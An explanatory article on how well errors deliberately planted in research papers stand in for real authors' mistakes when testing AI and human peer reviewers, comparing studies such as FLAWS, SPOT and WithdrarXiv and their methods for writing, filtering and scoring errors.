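# How well planted errors represent real flaws in research papers

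## Why plant errors in papers, and what would make them representative?

Researchers can test a reviewer of scientific papers by planting a known mistake in a paper and checking whether the review reports it. The reviewer can be a human referee or a reviewer system, which is an AI model with its prompt and tools. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran such a test on 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. One preprint, on the analysis of gravitational-wave signals, contained the claim that a new method was about 200 times faster and cut a computation from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. An AI model following the researchers' instructions changed the 4 to a 6. Thirteen hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes, so a reader can see that the altered sentence contradicts itself without knowing any astrophysics.

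The researchers scored each review of the altered paper by giving the review and a record of the change to three AI models from different companies. Each model voted on whether the review had found the error, and the majority decided. If the vote was split or the models were unsure, one model judged again with access to the whole paper. Criticizing something else in the same paragraph would not count as finding the error. The three models agreed on the first vote in 93.5% of cases, but the researchers compared the verdicts with a human's on only one paper.

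### The missing answer key

A detection rate is the share of a paper's errors that a reviewer finds. Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains. Natural errors are those that authors make unintentionally and fail to notice, and referees and readers often miss them too. A reviewer that reports six natural errors may have found all of them or a tenth.

Researchers have tried substitutes for the missing list. One is to use human referees' comments as the answer key, but reviewers differ widely in what they criticise. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared the paragraphs that human referees criticised in 70 conference papers with those that three AI systems criticised. On average, both sides flagged 23% of the paragraphs that either side flagged in a paper. Another substitute is to use papers that their authors withdrew because of an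 error. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS* that the withdrawal notes often leave the exact error unclear, and that the paper may contain other errors. Human annotators can identify the errors, but the work is slow. One such effort identified 91 errors in 83 papers.

Planting errors avoids the problem because the tester knows what the errors are. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes a test built on planted contradictions, gives two reasons for using them: they clearly define what a reviewer system ought to find, and they are easy to produce in quantity. Researchers first used planted errors to test human journal reviewers, well before there were AI systems to test.

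Suppose a tester plants four errors in a real paper, usually called the host paper. A reviewer system returns ten comments, and three of them match planted errors. Its detection rate, which many sources call recall, is the share of known errors that it reports, in this case 3/4, or 75%. The answer key is much less useful for measuring precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, because the other seven comments may concern natural errors that were already in the host paper or things that are not wrong. If an expert checks those seven and finds that four describe real flaws, precision is 7/10. Without that check, it could be anywhere from 3/10 to 10/10.

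In practice, many comments match no planted error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them and made 512 comments in all. If each catch took one comment, that leaves more than 400 comments of unknown merit. Litvak accepts that the test measures recall but not precision.

A clean copy, the host paper without the planted error, helps somewhat. No complaint about a clean copy can be a catch, so the tester can collect a reviewer's other complaints and have someone judge them. But a clean copy may still contain flaws of its own, and it is hard to judge whether a complaint is justified without an answer key. When the AI judges of Zubeldia and colleagues had a record of the planted error, their votes correlated at 0.90 or above. When a similar panel judged whether general complaints about clean copies were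 justified, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58.

Natural errors in the host paper can also distort the detection rate. Xi and colleagues let a reviewer return at most ten suspect passages, so a reviewer that uses some of them on genuine mistakes gets no credit for those and has fewer left for the planted error. They tried to limit this by using only papers that had passed peer review at a large machine-learning conference.

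### Four senses of "representative"

Editors and authors want to know how well a reviewer does on natural errors. Planted errors are representative to the degree that results on them carry over to natural errors, and people can mean at least four things by "representative."

Planted errors can be representative in the sense that they have the same error mix as natural errors, meaning that the types occur in the same proportions. Published tests mostly set the mix by design. Zubeldia and colleagues planted almost equal numbers of errors in citations, numerics, mathematics and a general category. Litvak drew up 62 categories from existing checklists and sampled evenly across them. Nguyen and colleagues ended up with 1,123 false claims, 1,042 small edits to formulas, 979 experimental errors and 221 errors of reasoning. There were fewer errors of reasoning because they planted those only in proofs.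 None of these proportions comes from a count of natural errors. Litvak calls the natural distribution unknown, and Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their types may not reflect it.

Even with the right mix of types, the errors within a type may be too easy or too hard to catch. The runtime of 6 minutes is a numerical error. Zubeldia and colleagues planted another elsewhere, in a sentence that says 40% of models are inadmissible and the remaining 75% are acceptable. They also changed the upper limit of a ratio from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body of the paper. A tally by type would count all three the same, regardless of how hard each is to catch. The tester partly controls that difficulty. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models caught practically everything, and harder errors came from deleting information as well as altering it. All seven errors that no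 system caught in the final version were deletions.

Studies also differ in how many errors they plant per paper and how long the papers are. Xi and colleagues plant one error per paper, Zubeldia and colleagues four, Litvak ten, and Nguyen and colleagues between 29 and 60. Zubeldia and colleagues kept the number low because they think this is closer to a typical real paper. The number matters most for systems that report only their five to ten most pressing concerns, since they have little chance of covering dozens of errors, however good their judgement. Nguyen and colleagues think this is a likely reason two systems scored low in their test. Zubeldia and colleagues left out papers of more than 20 pages, while Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote 13 short papers, each with one deliberate error, instead of using real ones.

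The setting also includes the instructions the tester gives the reviewer. Liu and Shah told the model to check each claim and report any that was false, which is much more specific than an ordinary invitation to referee. Zubeldia and colleagues measured the effect of instructions by running Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, once with a single sentence asking for a referee report and once with long reviewing instructions. Its detection rate on the astrophysics papers rose from 28.8% to 61.0%, with the same model, tools and planted errors.

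The last sense is more modest, requiring only that a test put reviewers in the right order, even if it gets every absolute rate wrong. Results from Xi and colleagues show that this order can stay the same when the errors become harder to find. They had two language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5, plant errors separately, and then had five models search for both sets. With ten passages allowed, GPT 5 located 44.0% of Gemini's errors and 30.9% of its own. All five models did worse on GPT 5's errors, by 7 to 13 percentage points, but they ranked in the same order on both sets.

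If Gemini's errors were the test and GPT 5's were the real flaws, the test would identify the best reviewer but overstate how much it catches by 13 points. That is good enough for someone choosing between systems, but not for an editor who wants to know how many errors are still in the paper. Because both sets are planted, the comparison illustrates this distinction but doesn't show that rankings carry over to natural errors. The rankings can also differ between the two sets. If only the three top-ranked passages count, the model DeepSeek Reasoner comes second on Gemini's errors and fourth on GPT 5's.

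It is also unclear why GPT 5's errors were harder. They may be subtler, or GPT 5 may have discarded more of the easy ones. About 5% of its proposed errors remained at the end of the process, compared with 32% of Gemini's.

### The detection rate as a weighted sum

The error mix and the difficulty within each type combine in a simple formula. Let wₜ be the share of errors that belong to type t, and dₜ the detection rate for that type. The overall detection rate D is then

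D = Σ wₜdₜ

where the sum runs over all the types. If 80% of errors are numerical and a reviewer catches half of those, and it catches a quarter of the remaining 20%, its overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 45%.

Which reviewer looks better can depend on the shares. The table uses the rates Zubeldia and colleagues measured on astrophysics papers for Claude Code with the long instructions and for Skepthical. Skepthical is their own reviewer system, which looks up cited papers and runs code to check numbers. The last two rows show the formula's results for two different mixes.

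| | Skepthical | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Numerics | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| General issues | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| Overall, equal shares | 70.7% | 61.2% |
| Overall, 70% numerics and 10% of each other type | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Skepthical leads by more than nine points when each type of error has an equal share and trails by about three when most errors are numerical. The order flips only once numerical errors make up roughly 60% of the total, and nobody has claimed that natural errors are distributed that way. Other pairs are closer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with similar instructions, scored 61.3% overall on these papers against Claude Code's 61.0%, and a slight change in the mix is enough to determine which of those two ranks first.

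Planted and natural errors can differ in either factor. Write vₜ for the share of type t among natural errors and eₜ for the rate at which the same reviewer catches natural errors of that type. The gap between the two overall rates then splits into two parts:

D(planted) − D(natural) = Σ (wₜ − vₜ)dₜ + Σ vₜ(dₜ − eₜ)

The first sum is the part due to the mix. The second is the part due to difficulty within types, and it also includes the effect of the setting, because a different prompt or a more crowded paper changes the rate for each type. The two sums can have opposite signs and cancel, so a planted set could give the right overall figure while being wrong about both the mix and the difficulty.

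Litvak suggests weighting the results by how often each type of error occurs in a random sample of real papers. This would replace wₜ with vₜ and remove the first sum, but it would not change the second. It also cannot help with a type of error that nobody planted, because there is no dₜ to weight.

How much of a gap in catch rates counts as a difference in mix, and how much as a difference in difficulty, also depends on how finely the tester divides the error types. Citation errors made up about a quarter of the planted set in both of the fields that Zubeldia and colleagues studied, yet GPT-5.5 with the long instructions caught 18% of them in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. Part of this gap seems to come from the models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. The errors also differed, since general knowledge of the field could expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in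 machine learning but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The whole gap counts as a difference in difficulty if citation errors are a single type, but some of it becomes a difference in mix if the tester separates errors that general knowledge exposes from errors that require opening the cited paper.

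## How are errors planted?

The mix of errors in a planted set and the set's difficulty depend on how builders write the errors and which ones they discard. Some builders write errors by hand or work through a list of error types. Others have a language model undermine a paper's main claims or edit passages selected by a program. In most recent sets, builders also filter the errors, which strongly affects how hard the test is.

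### By hand and from a list

In 2023, Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers by hand, which gave them close control over each planted error. Short papers also leave little room for unintended errors that would confuse the count. But reviewers don't have to find the flaw among many pages of sound work, and writing whole papers by hand is too slow for a set of several hundred. Xi and colleagues recount that GPT-4 struggled with the 13 papers when prompted for a general review and did better when prompted to find errors. Models have improved so much since then that this result is mainly of historical interest.

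Litvak started from a list of 62 error categories, built together with Anthropic's model Claude and drawn partly from INSPECT-SR, a checklist for identifying problematic clinical trials. The categories range from statistical mistakes to doubtful measures and unsupported causal claims. A list ensures that a test covers many kinds of error, including some that a model might never invent on its own. But it covers only the mistakes its compilers thought of, and an error type from the list may have little to do with a given paper's argument. Xi and colleagues raise both objections to lists in general.

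Litvak's first set of errors was too easy. After several rewrites, Litvak replaced it with one that relied partly on deleting text from the papers. One paper lost a statistical step that a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) needs, and another lost the sentence explaining how its main outcome was calculated. On the final version, each system caught between 30 and 71 errors, and together they caught 93.

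Those figures depend on where Litvak stopped rewriting. The same systems would probably have scored close to 100 on the first version, without being any better at reviewing papers. Litvak also judged the early versions by how well AI models did on them, so the final set probably leans towards errors those models handle badly. Deletion also changes the task, because the reviewer must notice that a sentence is missing instead of pointing to a wrong one.

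### Breaking a claim

Xi and colleagues built their set, FLAWS, by starting from what a paper claims and looking for a change that would undermine it, rather than working from a list of error types. They used the LaTeX source (the text files from which authors typeset their papers) of 623 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They ran the following steps once with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writing model and once with GPT 5.

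1. The model reads the source and lists the paper's main falsifiable claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the paper no longer supports the claim, and explains what is now wrong. The prompt asks for a conceptual error that resembles a genuine mistake by the authors. It rules out numerical typos and misused citations, and it requires that a reader can identify the error from the text alone.
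3. A fresh instance of the model discards changes that openly announce an error or merely point out a weakness that the paper already had.
4. Another fresh instance reads the change and its explanation and predicts how often a language model reviewing the paper would find it. If the answer is more than about 20% of the time, the error goes.
5. A program searches the source for the passage to replace. If it finds no close match, it drops the error, because the model has probably misquoted the paper.
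6. The model marks any other passages that the change has made wrong. These join the answer key.
7. A fresh instance receives the altered source, along with the information that someone has tried to break a claim in it, and names up to ten suspect passages. If one of them matches the answer key, the error goes.
8. A program typesets the altered paper as a PDF and drops it if this fails. Where several altered versions of a paper remain, Xi and colleagues pick one at random.

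One of their examples comes from a study of collusion rings, groups of referees who bid to review one another's papers. A conference assigns papers by a score S, which depends on how similar the paper is to the referee's own work (T) and on whether the referee has bid for it (b = 1 if so, otherwise 0). The original paper uses S = ½T × 2ᵇ, so a bid doubles the score. Gemini changed this to S = ½T + 0.1b. At a similarity of 0.52, the average in one of the datasets, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 under the original formula but only to 0.36 under the altered one, so bids would often not change who reviews which paper. The paper's finding that undetected colluders obtain up to 30% of the papers they want no longer follows from the method it describes.

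When Gemini later reviewed the altered paper, it missed the error. xAI's Grok 4 quoted the altered formula sixth in its list of suspect passages.

The 30% in the altered paper still comes from the original formula, because nobody reran the experiment. Running it with the weaker bonus would probably have produced different numbers and might have led to a different conclusion. Any error planted in the methods section of a finished study creates this mismatch between methods and results, unless the planter also invents new results.

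Xi and colleagues score reviewers on whether they locate the error. For the collusion paper, the answer key lists the altered formula and five passages that report the colluders' success. Quoting any of these counts as finding the error, whatever the reviewer thinks is wrong there. Nguyen and colleagues also require the reviewer's explanation to identify the planted error. Scoring on location alone may not matter much in practice. In FLAWS, the automatic verdict matched the human verdict in 246 of the 253 cases where two annotators agreed on whether a model had found an error.

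Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, also target a paper's reasoning, using nearly 150 full papers. They compare reviews of a paper with reviews of a counterfactual version with altered research logic, so they know what could have caused a difference between the reviews. They alter only logic that a reviewer can check from the paper alone.

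Dycke and Gurevych's reviewer systems write an ordinary review and aren't told to look for errors. According to Xi and colleagues, a small language model then measures how much the review's attention to soundness changes. Writing an ordinary review is a more realistic task than searching for errors, but the result is a shift in emphasis, not a detection rate. A system could mention the planted error in one sentence and barely change the review's emphasis, or criticize the paper's soundness more without finding the error.

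### Editing chosen passages

Nguyen and colleagues first find passages where an error could go, then choose which error to plant. A program scans the source of 74 papers for these passages. The papers come from eight subject classes of the preprint server arXiv, including computational complexity, econometrics and genomics. The choice of error depends on the kind of passage. An equation can get a wrong sign, index or number, and a theorem can lose a condition it needs. In a paragraph about an experiment, the error can be a confusion of cause and effect, or an added statement that the researchers repeated the experiment and reported only the best run.

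A single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, selects the passages and writes the edits. In 96 of 222 runs it altered every passage available, so it left some out in only 126. In those runs it chose long equations more often than short ones, altering 44% of those in the longest quarter and 22% of those in the shortest quarter.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checks whether each new passage is well formed, whether there is evidence to judge it by, whether it conflicts with that evidence, and whether the change is only cosmetic. The evidence is usually another passage in the same paper, though some faulty research practices count as errors on their own. This check makes it possible to say why an edit is wrong. It also means that many planted errors contradict something else in the paper, so a careful reviewer can notice the problem in either place.

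The best system in this test was OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewer that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. Using GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6% of the errors in a subset of 24 papers. GPT-5.5 with a single simple prompt caught 59.8%. Nguyen and colleagues ran only cheaper models on all 74 papers, and the best of those caught 55.4% with OpenAIReview.

Zubeldia and colleagues grade their edits by severity. Each of their four types comes in a subtle, a clear and a blatant form:

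| | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A quoted value is slightly off | The paper misattributes a method | The paper reverses a cited conclusion |
| Numerics | Abstract and body differ in the second decimal | Two digits have changed places | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | An operator is wrong | The units make no sense |
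| General issues | A typo | Methods and results disagree | The abstract contradicts the body |

Every paper receives all twelve combinations, spread over three copies with four errors each. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the 30 papers yielded 357 errors instead of 360. A language model proposes each edit, and a program either accepts it or has the model try again.

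The table shows how much builders differ over what counts as an error. A quarter of these errors concern citations, and the mildest general issue is a typo. Xi and colleagues forbid their writing models to misuse citations and tell reviewers not to report typos. A reviewer that followed their instructions would lose points on the other test for leaving typos unreported.

Zubeldia and colleagues found that Skepthical led GPT-5.5 with long instructions by 70.6% to 61.3% on the astrophysics papers, but not on the machine-learning papers, where the figures were 76.7% and 81.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost every system caught more errors as severity rose, and the strongest ones still caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. The systems ranked in nearly the same order at each severity level, so how subtle natural errors are may not matter much for choosing between systems, though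 it matters a great deal for the detection rate. The designers calibrated the levels within each error type and not across types, so a subtle citation error may be much harder to find than a subtle numerical one.

### Checking that a planted error is an error

A language model asked to plant an error may not produce a real one. Xi and colleagues had machine-learning researchers examine the errors that Gemini and GPT 5 each planted in the same 59 papers. The researchers judged 53 of Gemini's 59 and 57 of GPT 5's 59 to be valid scientific errors. The failures restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or drew attention to a limitation the paper already had.

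Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their 3,365 edits, ten of each type. They judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous. Some of the doubtful ones were clumsy replacements. In one case the program replaced only part of a number and left 5 × 10⁻¹²10⁻⁶, which looks more like a typesetting accident than a mistake about magnitude. Litvak spot-checked the 100 errors and went over the set several times, but did not verify every one by hand against a close reading of the papers.

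Invalid errors lower the maximum score, because a perfect reviewer would not report them. If the sample of Gemini's errors is typical, such a reviewer would score about 90% on that half of FLAWS. For Nguyen and colleagues' edits, the maximum would be between 82.5% and 95%, depending on how many of the ambiguous edits are really errors. A score of 71.6% is therefore closer to the maximum than it would be if every planted error were valid.

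The annotators confirmed that something was wrong in the altered paper, but an error can be valid without resembling one an author would make. Xi and colleagues asked their models for realistic mistakes but did not report testing whether the results were realistic. Nguyen and colleagues state that their check does not establish whether the errors represent those that experts care about most.

### What the filters remove

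The following table gives the number of errors in FLAWS that remained after each step, as reported by Xi and colleagues.

| Errors remaining | GPT 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| After removing invalid errors | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| After removing those the model judged too easy | 1,722 | 3,373 |
| After matching the passage to the source | 1,358 | 2,971 |
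| After removing those the model found itself | 632 | 1,560 |
| After typesetting | 468 | 1,287 |
| Final set, one per paper | 265 | 448 |

GPT 5 threw out 81% of its valid errors because it judged them too easy, and Gemini threw out 16%. When each model then searched for its own remaining errors, the results were similar, with GPT 5 finding 53% and Gemini 47%. So most of GPT 5's errors were dropped because the model predicted that reviewers would find them, and only 726 because it found them itself. It made that prediction while it could see the explanation of the error, which can make a flaw look obvious. Nobody tested how many of the 7,383 rejected errors reviewers would have missed.

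The search in step 7 makes a set harder in a way that is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that the model finds a particular error in one reading. The error survives the search with probability 1 − p. If the same model reads the survivors again under the same conditions, its expected detection rate is

(mean of p(1 − p)) / (mean of (1 − p))

where both means run over the errors before the search. Suppose a set has 100 easy errors with p = 0.8 and 100 hard ones with p = 0.2. The model finds half of them on average. The search then leaves 20 easy errors and 80 hard ones, and on a second reading the model finds 16 of each, or 32%. Its score has dropped by 18 points although its ability is the same. If every error had the same p, the search would make the set smaller but no harder.

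The real figures follow this pattern. GPT 5 found 53% of its errors in the search and 30.9% of those it had missed in the final test, while Gemini's rate fell from 47% to 23.4%. The final test differed from the search in that the models read a PDF, the prompt did not say the paper had been altered, and the scoring was more lenient. Still, the result for GPT 5 shows that some of the errors left by the filter are ones the model can find.

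Filtering also changes the error mix. By GPT 5's own classification, implementation errors, such as an experiment that does not match the theory, made up 24% of its valid errors but only 6% of its final set. Xi and colleagues looked at some of the errors before and after filtering and saw four main reasons for removal: the error was mathematically trivial, directly contradicted another part of the paper, described a method that obviously could not work, or went against well-known principles of the field.

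Nguyen and colleagues filter for almost the opposite property. Their checking model usually requires an edit to contradict the rest of the paper, and it isn't instructed to remove easy ones. Of the 3,670 edits that their writing model produced, 3,365 (92%) ended up in the papers, compared with 5% for GPT 5 in FLAWS.

The best detection rate in FLAWS was 39.1%, by GPT 5 with ten passages allowed. The best in the test by Nguyen and colleagues was 71.6%, by the newer GPT-5.5 inside a purpose-built reviewer system with no ten-passage limit, so the filters may not account for the whole difference. The two rates also shouldn't be read as a measure of progress between the models, because the errors were selected so differently.

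### The model that writes the errors

GPT 5's errors were harder to find than Gemini's, even for models that had written neither set. With ten passages allowed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 25.0% of Gemini's errors and 15.5% of GPT 5's. DeepSeek Reasoner found 39.3% and 28.3%, and Grok 4 found 25.9% and 19.2%. So the difference cannot come only from each writing model's trouble finding errors it had already missed. GPT 5's stricter filtering, shown in the filter table, is a plausible explanation. GPT 5 may also write subtler errors, and only a test in which one model filters both sets could rule that out.

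The 39.1% depends on how many errors each model contributed. Gemini wrote 448 and GPT 5 only 265, and with equal numbers the figure would have been about 37.5%. One step of the filter also put GPT 5 at a disadvantage in the overall figure by removing errors it could find. Xi and colleagues exclude pairings affected by this filtering from the statistical model behind their ranking, but not from the raw percentages.

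GPT 5 was similarly strict on papers outside machine learning. When Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 papers from other areas of computer science, 7% of GPT 5's errors and 32% of Gemini's survived, almost the same shares as before.

The choice of model to write the errors can also distort comparisons between fields. Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the errors in astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write those in machine-learning papers. Nearly all the systems scored higher on the machine-learning papers. Their better knowledge of that literature is a good explanation for the difference on citation errors, but the two sets of errors were also written by different models. In FLAWS, the gap in scores between the two writing models' errors is as large as many of the gaps between these two fields.

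A model that writes errors can also make them too easy to find. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that write and check their errors may share biases with the models under test. If so, the planted errors would tend to be ones that language models notice easily, and the detection rate would overstate how many of the important errors the reviewer catches.

### Harder or easier than natural errors?

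Reviewers' absolute score on a set of planted errors depends partly on how the builder filtered the errors. The same reviewers will score high if the builder keeps every valid error and low if the builder keeps only those that a strong model missed. Neither choice is wrong. Builders have a reason to make their errors hard, because a test on which everyone scores close to 100% cannot separate good systems from bad ones, but that reason is unrelated to how hard natural errors are.

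Natural errors are filtered too, since those in a submitted manuscript got past the authors and those in a published paper also got past the referees. People get tired and skip tables, so several readers can miss a column of percentages that adds up to 115, while a language model that checks the sum will find the error at once. The FLAWS procedure would probably discard such an error as too easy. If authors make many mistakes of this sort, a model reviewer will do better on natural errors than the 39.1% on FLAWS suggests.

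Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because builders want errors that a reader can establish from the paper. Xi and colleagues ask for this in their prompt, Nguyen and colleagues have a model look for the evidence, and Dycke and Gurevych alter only logic that the paper itself contains. An author's mistake may instead lie in the data, in the analysis code or in a step that the paper never mentions. The most similar planted errors are the citation errors of Zubeldia and colleagues, many of which a reviewer can confirm only by opening another paper. Skepthical, which always retrieves cited papers, was the only system to catch more than 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Whether planted errors are too hard or too easy overall depends on which mistakes authors actually make.

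## What do real errors in papers look like?

Researchers learn about natural errors when an author withdraws a paper, a reader complains, a journal prints a correction, or somebody searches published papers for mistakes. Collections built in these ways differ in which errors are common and how hard the errors are to find. In 2025, the same AI model found about half of the errors in one collection and a fifth of those in another.

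### Withdrawn and retracted papers

One large collection comes from arXiv, where authors who withdraw a preprint can leave a short note explaining why. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) gathered the notes up to September 2024 in WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers. They used GPT-4 to sort the notes into ten reasons for withdrawal, and its labels agreed closely with their own on a sample of 1,620 notes.

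The most common reason was a critical error (6,018 cases, about 40%). Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, and 2,843 had become part of another publication. Rao and colleagues found eight themes among the critical errors: errors in proofs, gaps in mathematical arguments, misunderstood theory, wrong assumptions or misread sources, miscalculations, faulty experiments or data analysis, flawed methods, and wrong figures. They don't count the notes under each theme, so the list doesn't show how common each kind of error is.

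Only the author's word confirms these errors, but it is good evidence, since few people withdraw a paper they think is sound. The collection leans heavily towards mathematics. Authors withdrew 8.0% of papers in differential geometry and 4.7% in combinatorics, compared with 1.3% in machine learning. Rao and colleagues suggest that this is because mathematical research is hard to validate. Mathematicians may also find out about their errors more often, because a colleague can refute a theorem more conclusively than an experiment. ArXiv also lets authors replace a paper with a corrected version, so an error they can repair may never lead to a withdrawal.

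Many of the notes contain little more than a statement that the paper has mistakes. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used a language model to select notes that clearly stated the error, leaving 2,190 of the 6,018. They then checked these by hand and removed duplicates, a suspicious group of notes with identical wording, and errors that a reader probably could not detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data or a mistake in a key cited paper. The remaining 1,225 cases form the test set WithdrarXiv-Check. Half of the papers are in mathematics and about a quarter in physics. Statistics, biology, economics, finance and electrical engineering together make up less than 4%.

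Zhang and Abernethy ran five models on 245 of these papers and let each report up to five problems per paper. OpenAI's o3 did best and found the author's stated error in 48.2% of the papers. A match counted only if both judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself, accepted it. With Gemini alone as judge, o3's score would have been 80.4%, and with o3 alone, 50.2%. In one case, a model reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the author's note mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. Judging planted errors is easier because the judge can see exactly what the tester changed.

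Journal retractions come from a different population of papers. Vedran Katavić, a retraction researcher quoted in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, thinks peer review generally removes factual and methodological errors before publication. Retractions are also rare. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports 3,640 later retractions among about 10.3 million biomedical papers that cited no retracted work, or roughly one in 2,800.

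The stated reasons for retraction are often too broad to identify an error type. In *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024), 23.25% of the retractions involved problems with data, 25.5% had several causes, and another 15% were research articles retracted for unknown reasons. We can't tell from a label such as "data-related" whether a careful referee could have spotted the problem in the manuscript.

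### Errors that authors confirmed: SPOT

Readers also report errors on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, often anonymously. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) combined PubPeer comments with WithdrarXiv notes to build SPOT, a test set of 91 natural errors in 83 papers.

They first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, select comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table. This left 1,855 cases from WithdrarXiv and 25,378 from PubPeer. They then removed reports that a reader could verify only with other papers, data or code, as well as papers from before 2024, which the models under test might have seen in training. Only 58 cases from WithdrarXiv and 215 from PubPeer remained.

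For the PubPeer cases, Son and colleagues required a reply from the authors acknowledging the mistake. For the WithdrarXiv cases, they accepted the withdrawal as an acknowledgement. Human annotators then checked that the error was identifiable from the paper alone and still visible in the archived PDF, and a second group audited their work. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

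| Type of error in SPOT | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Equation or proof | Incorrect derivations | 37 |
| Figure duplication | Reused or manipulated images | 27 |
| Data inconsistency | Values that differ between text, tables and figures | 18 |
| Statistical reporting | Misused statistics or unsuitable tests | 4 |
| Reagent identity | Mislabelled or incorrect materials | 3 |
| Experiment setup | Missing controls or misreported protocols | 2 |

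Son and colleagues derived the error types from the errors they collected, hoping to capture the real distribution. But they removed some duplicated figures, which would otherwise have dominated the set, so the proportions are partly their choice. Some duplicated images may also be deliberate manipulations, which would not count as natural errors. A tester who edits only a paper's text and formulas cannot plant a duplicated figure.

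In May 2025, Son and colleagues reported results for ten models, each run eight times on every paper. A model's answer counted only if it gave the right location and described the right error. The best model, o3, detected 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, detecting 10.1% with a precision of 3.1%.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. On the 48 errors that a reader can detect without looking at the figures, o3's single-attempt detection rate was 34.6%. These differences between types help to explain why o3 did so much better on WithdrarXiv-Check, which consists mostly of mathematics and physics papers. Scoring also differed, since Zhang and Abernethy did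 not require a matching location.

The precision figure is a lower bound. Son and colleagues counted every report that matched none of the 91 errors as false, even though they had not searched the papers for other mistakes. They defend this with case studies of two papers, in which experts examined the models' unmatched reports and found one real error, a wrong unit for a surface area. Two papers are weak evidence that the other 81 contain almost no other errors.

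The models have changed a great deal since then. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) reports new scores for 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses Gemini to examine the paper section by section and then combines the reports, found 89.7%.

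Jayaram and colleagues set these figures beside the earlier 21.1%, but that rate covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated figures. They acknowledge that their grader was also more lenient, since it accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error. For errors in equations and proofs, o3's earlier 62.6% is more relevant, although it took four attempts. PAT is easier to compare with Gemini alone, because both were tested on the same errors with the same grader. The new scores leave out 62 of SPOT's errors, so they don't show whether models have become better at finding duplicated images or mismatched data.

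Newer models may also have been exposed to the answers. The training data of a 2026 model may include the corrections and withdrawal notes, and the last stage of PAT can search the web. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no web access for this reason.

### Looking for errors that nobody has reported

Withdrawals and complaints reveal only errors that somebody noticed. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to search a random sample of 2,500 papers from two large machine-learning conferences and a journal. One GPT-5 call listed objective mistakes, and a second removed those it classified as false positives and marked any that might affect a paper's results or seriously mislead readers. The instructions excluded matters of judgement such as the choice of experimental design.

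This procedure flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Of the flagged mistakes, 54.0% were in mathematics and formulas, 31.4% in text, 9.3% in tables and figures, and 5.3% in cross-references. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one mistake marked as potentially substantive.

Bianchi and colleagues checked all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They judged 86 of the confirmed flags to be substantive. They had chosen the 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag, so precision may differ on ordinary papers. Many of the false flags came from errors in converting the PDF to text, such as a lost square root sign.

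These figures make it doubtful that o3's unmatched reports on SPOT were nearly all wrong. GPT-5 is a stronger model and a second model call screened its reports, but the results may differ mainly because somebody read GPT-5's reports before deciding whether they were false.

To estimate how many mistakes GPT-5 had missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. GPT-5 caught 60.0% of them. If the precision and the detection rate both held for the whole sample, the average paper would contain about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 objective mistakes. But this calculation assumes that GPT-5 catches natural errors as often as planted ones.

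Older programs check narrower kinds of error. Statcheck, which researchers use mainly on psychology papers, recalculates p-values from the test statistics reported beside them. If a paper reports a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom and gives p = 0.01, the program flags it, because the two-sided value is about 0.036. It can do this consistently across thousands of papers, but it can't determine whether the test was suitable or which printed number is wrong.

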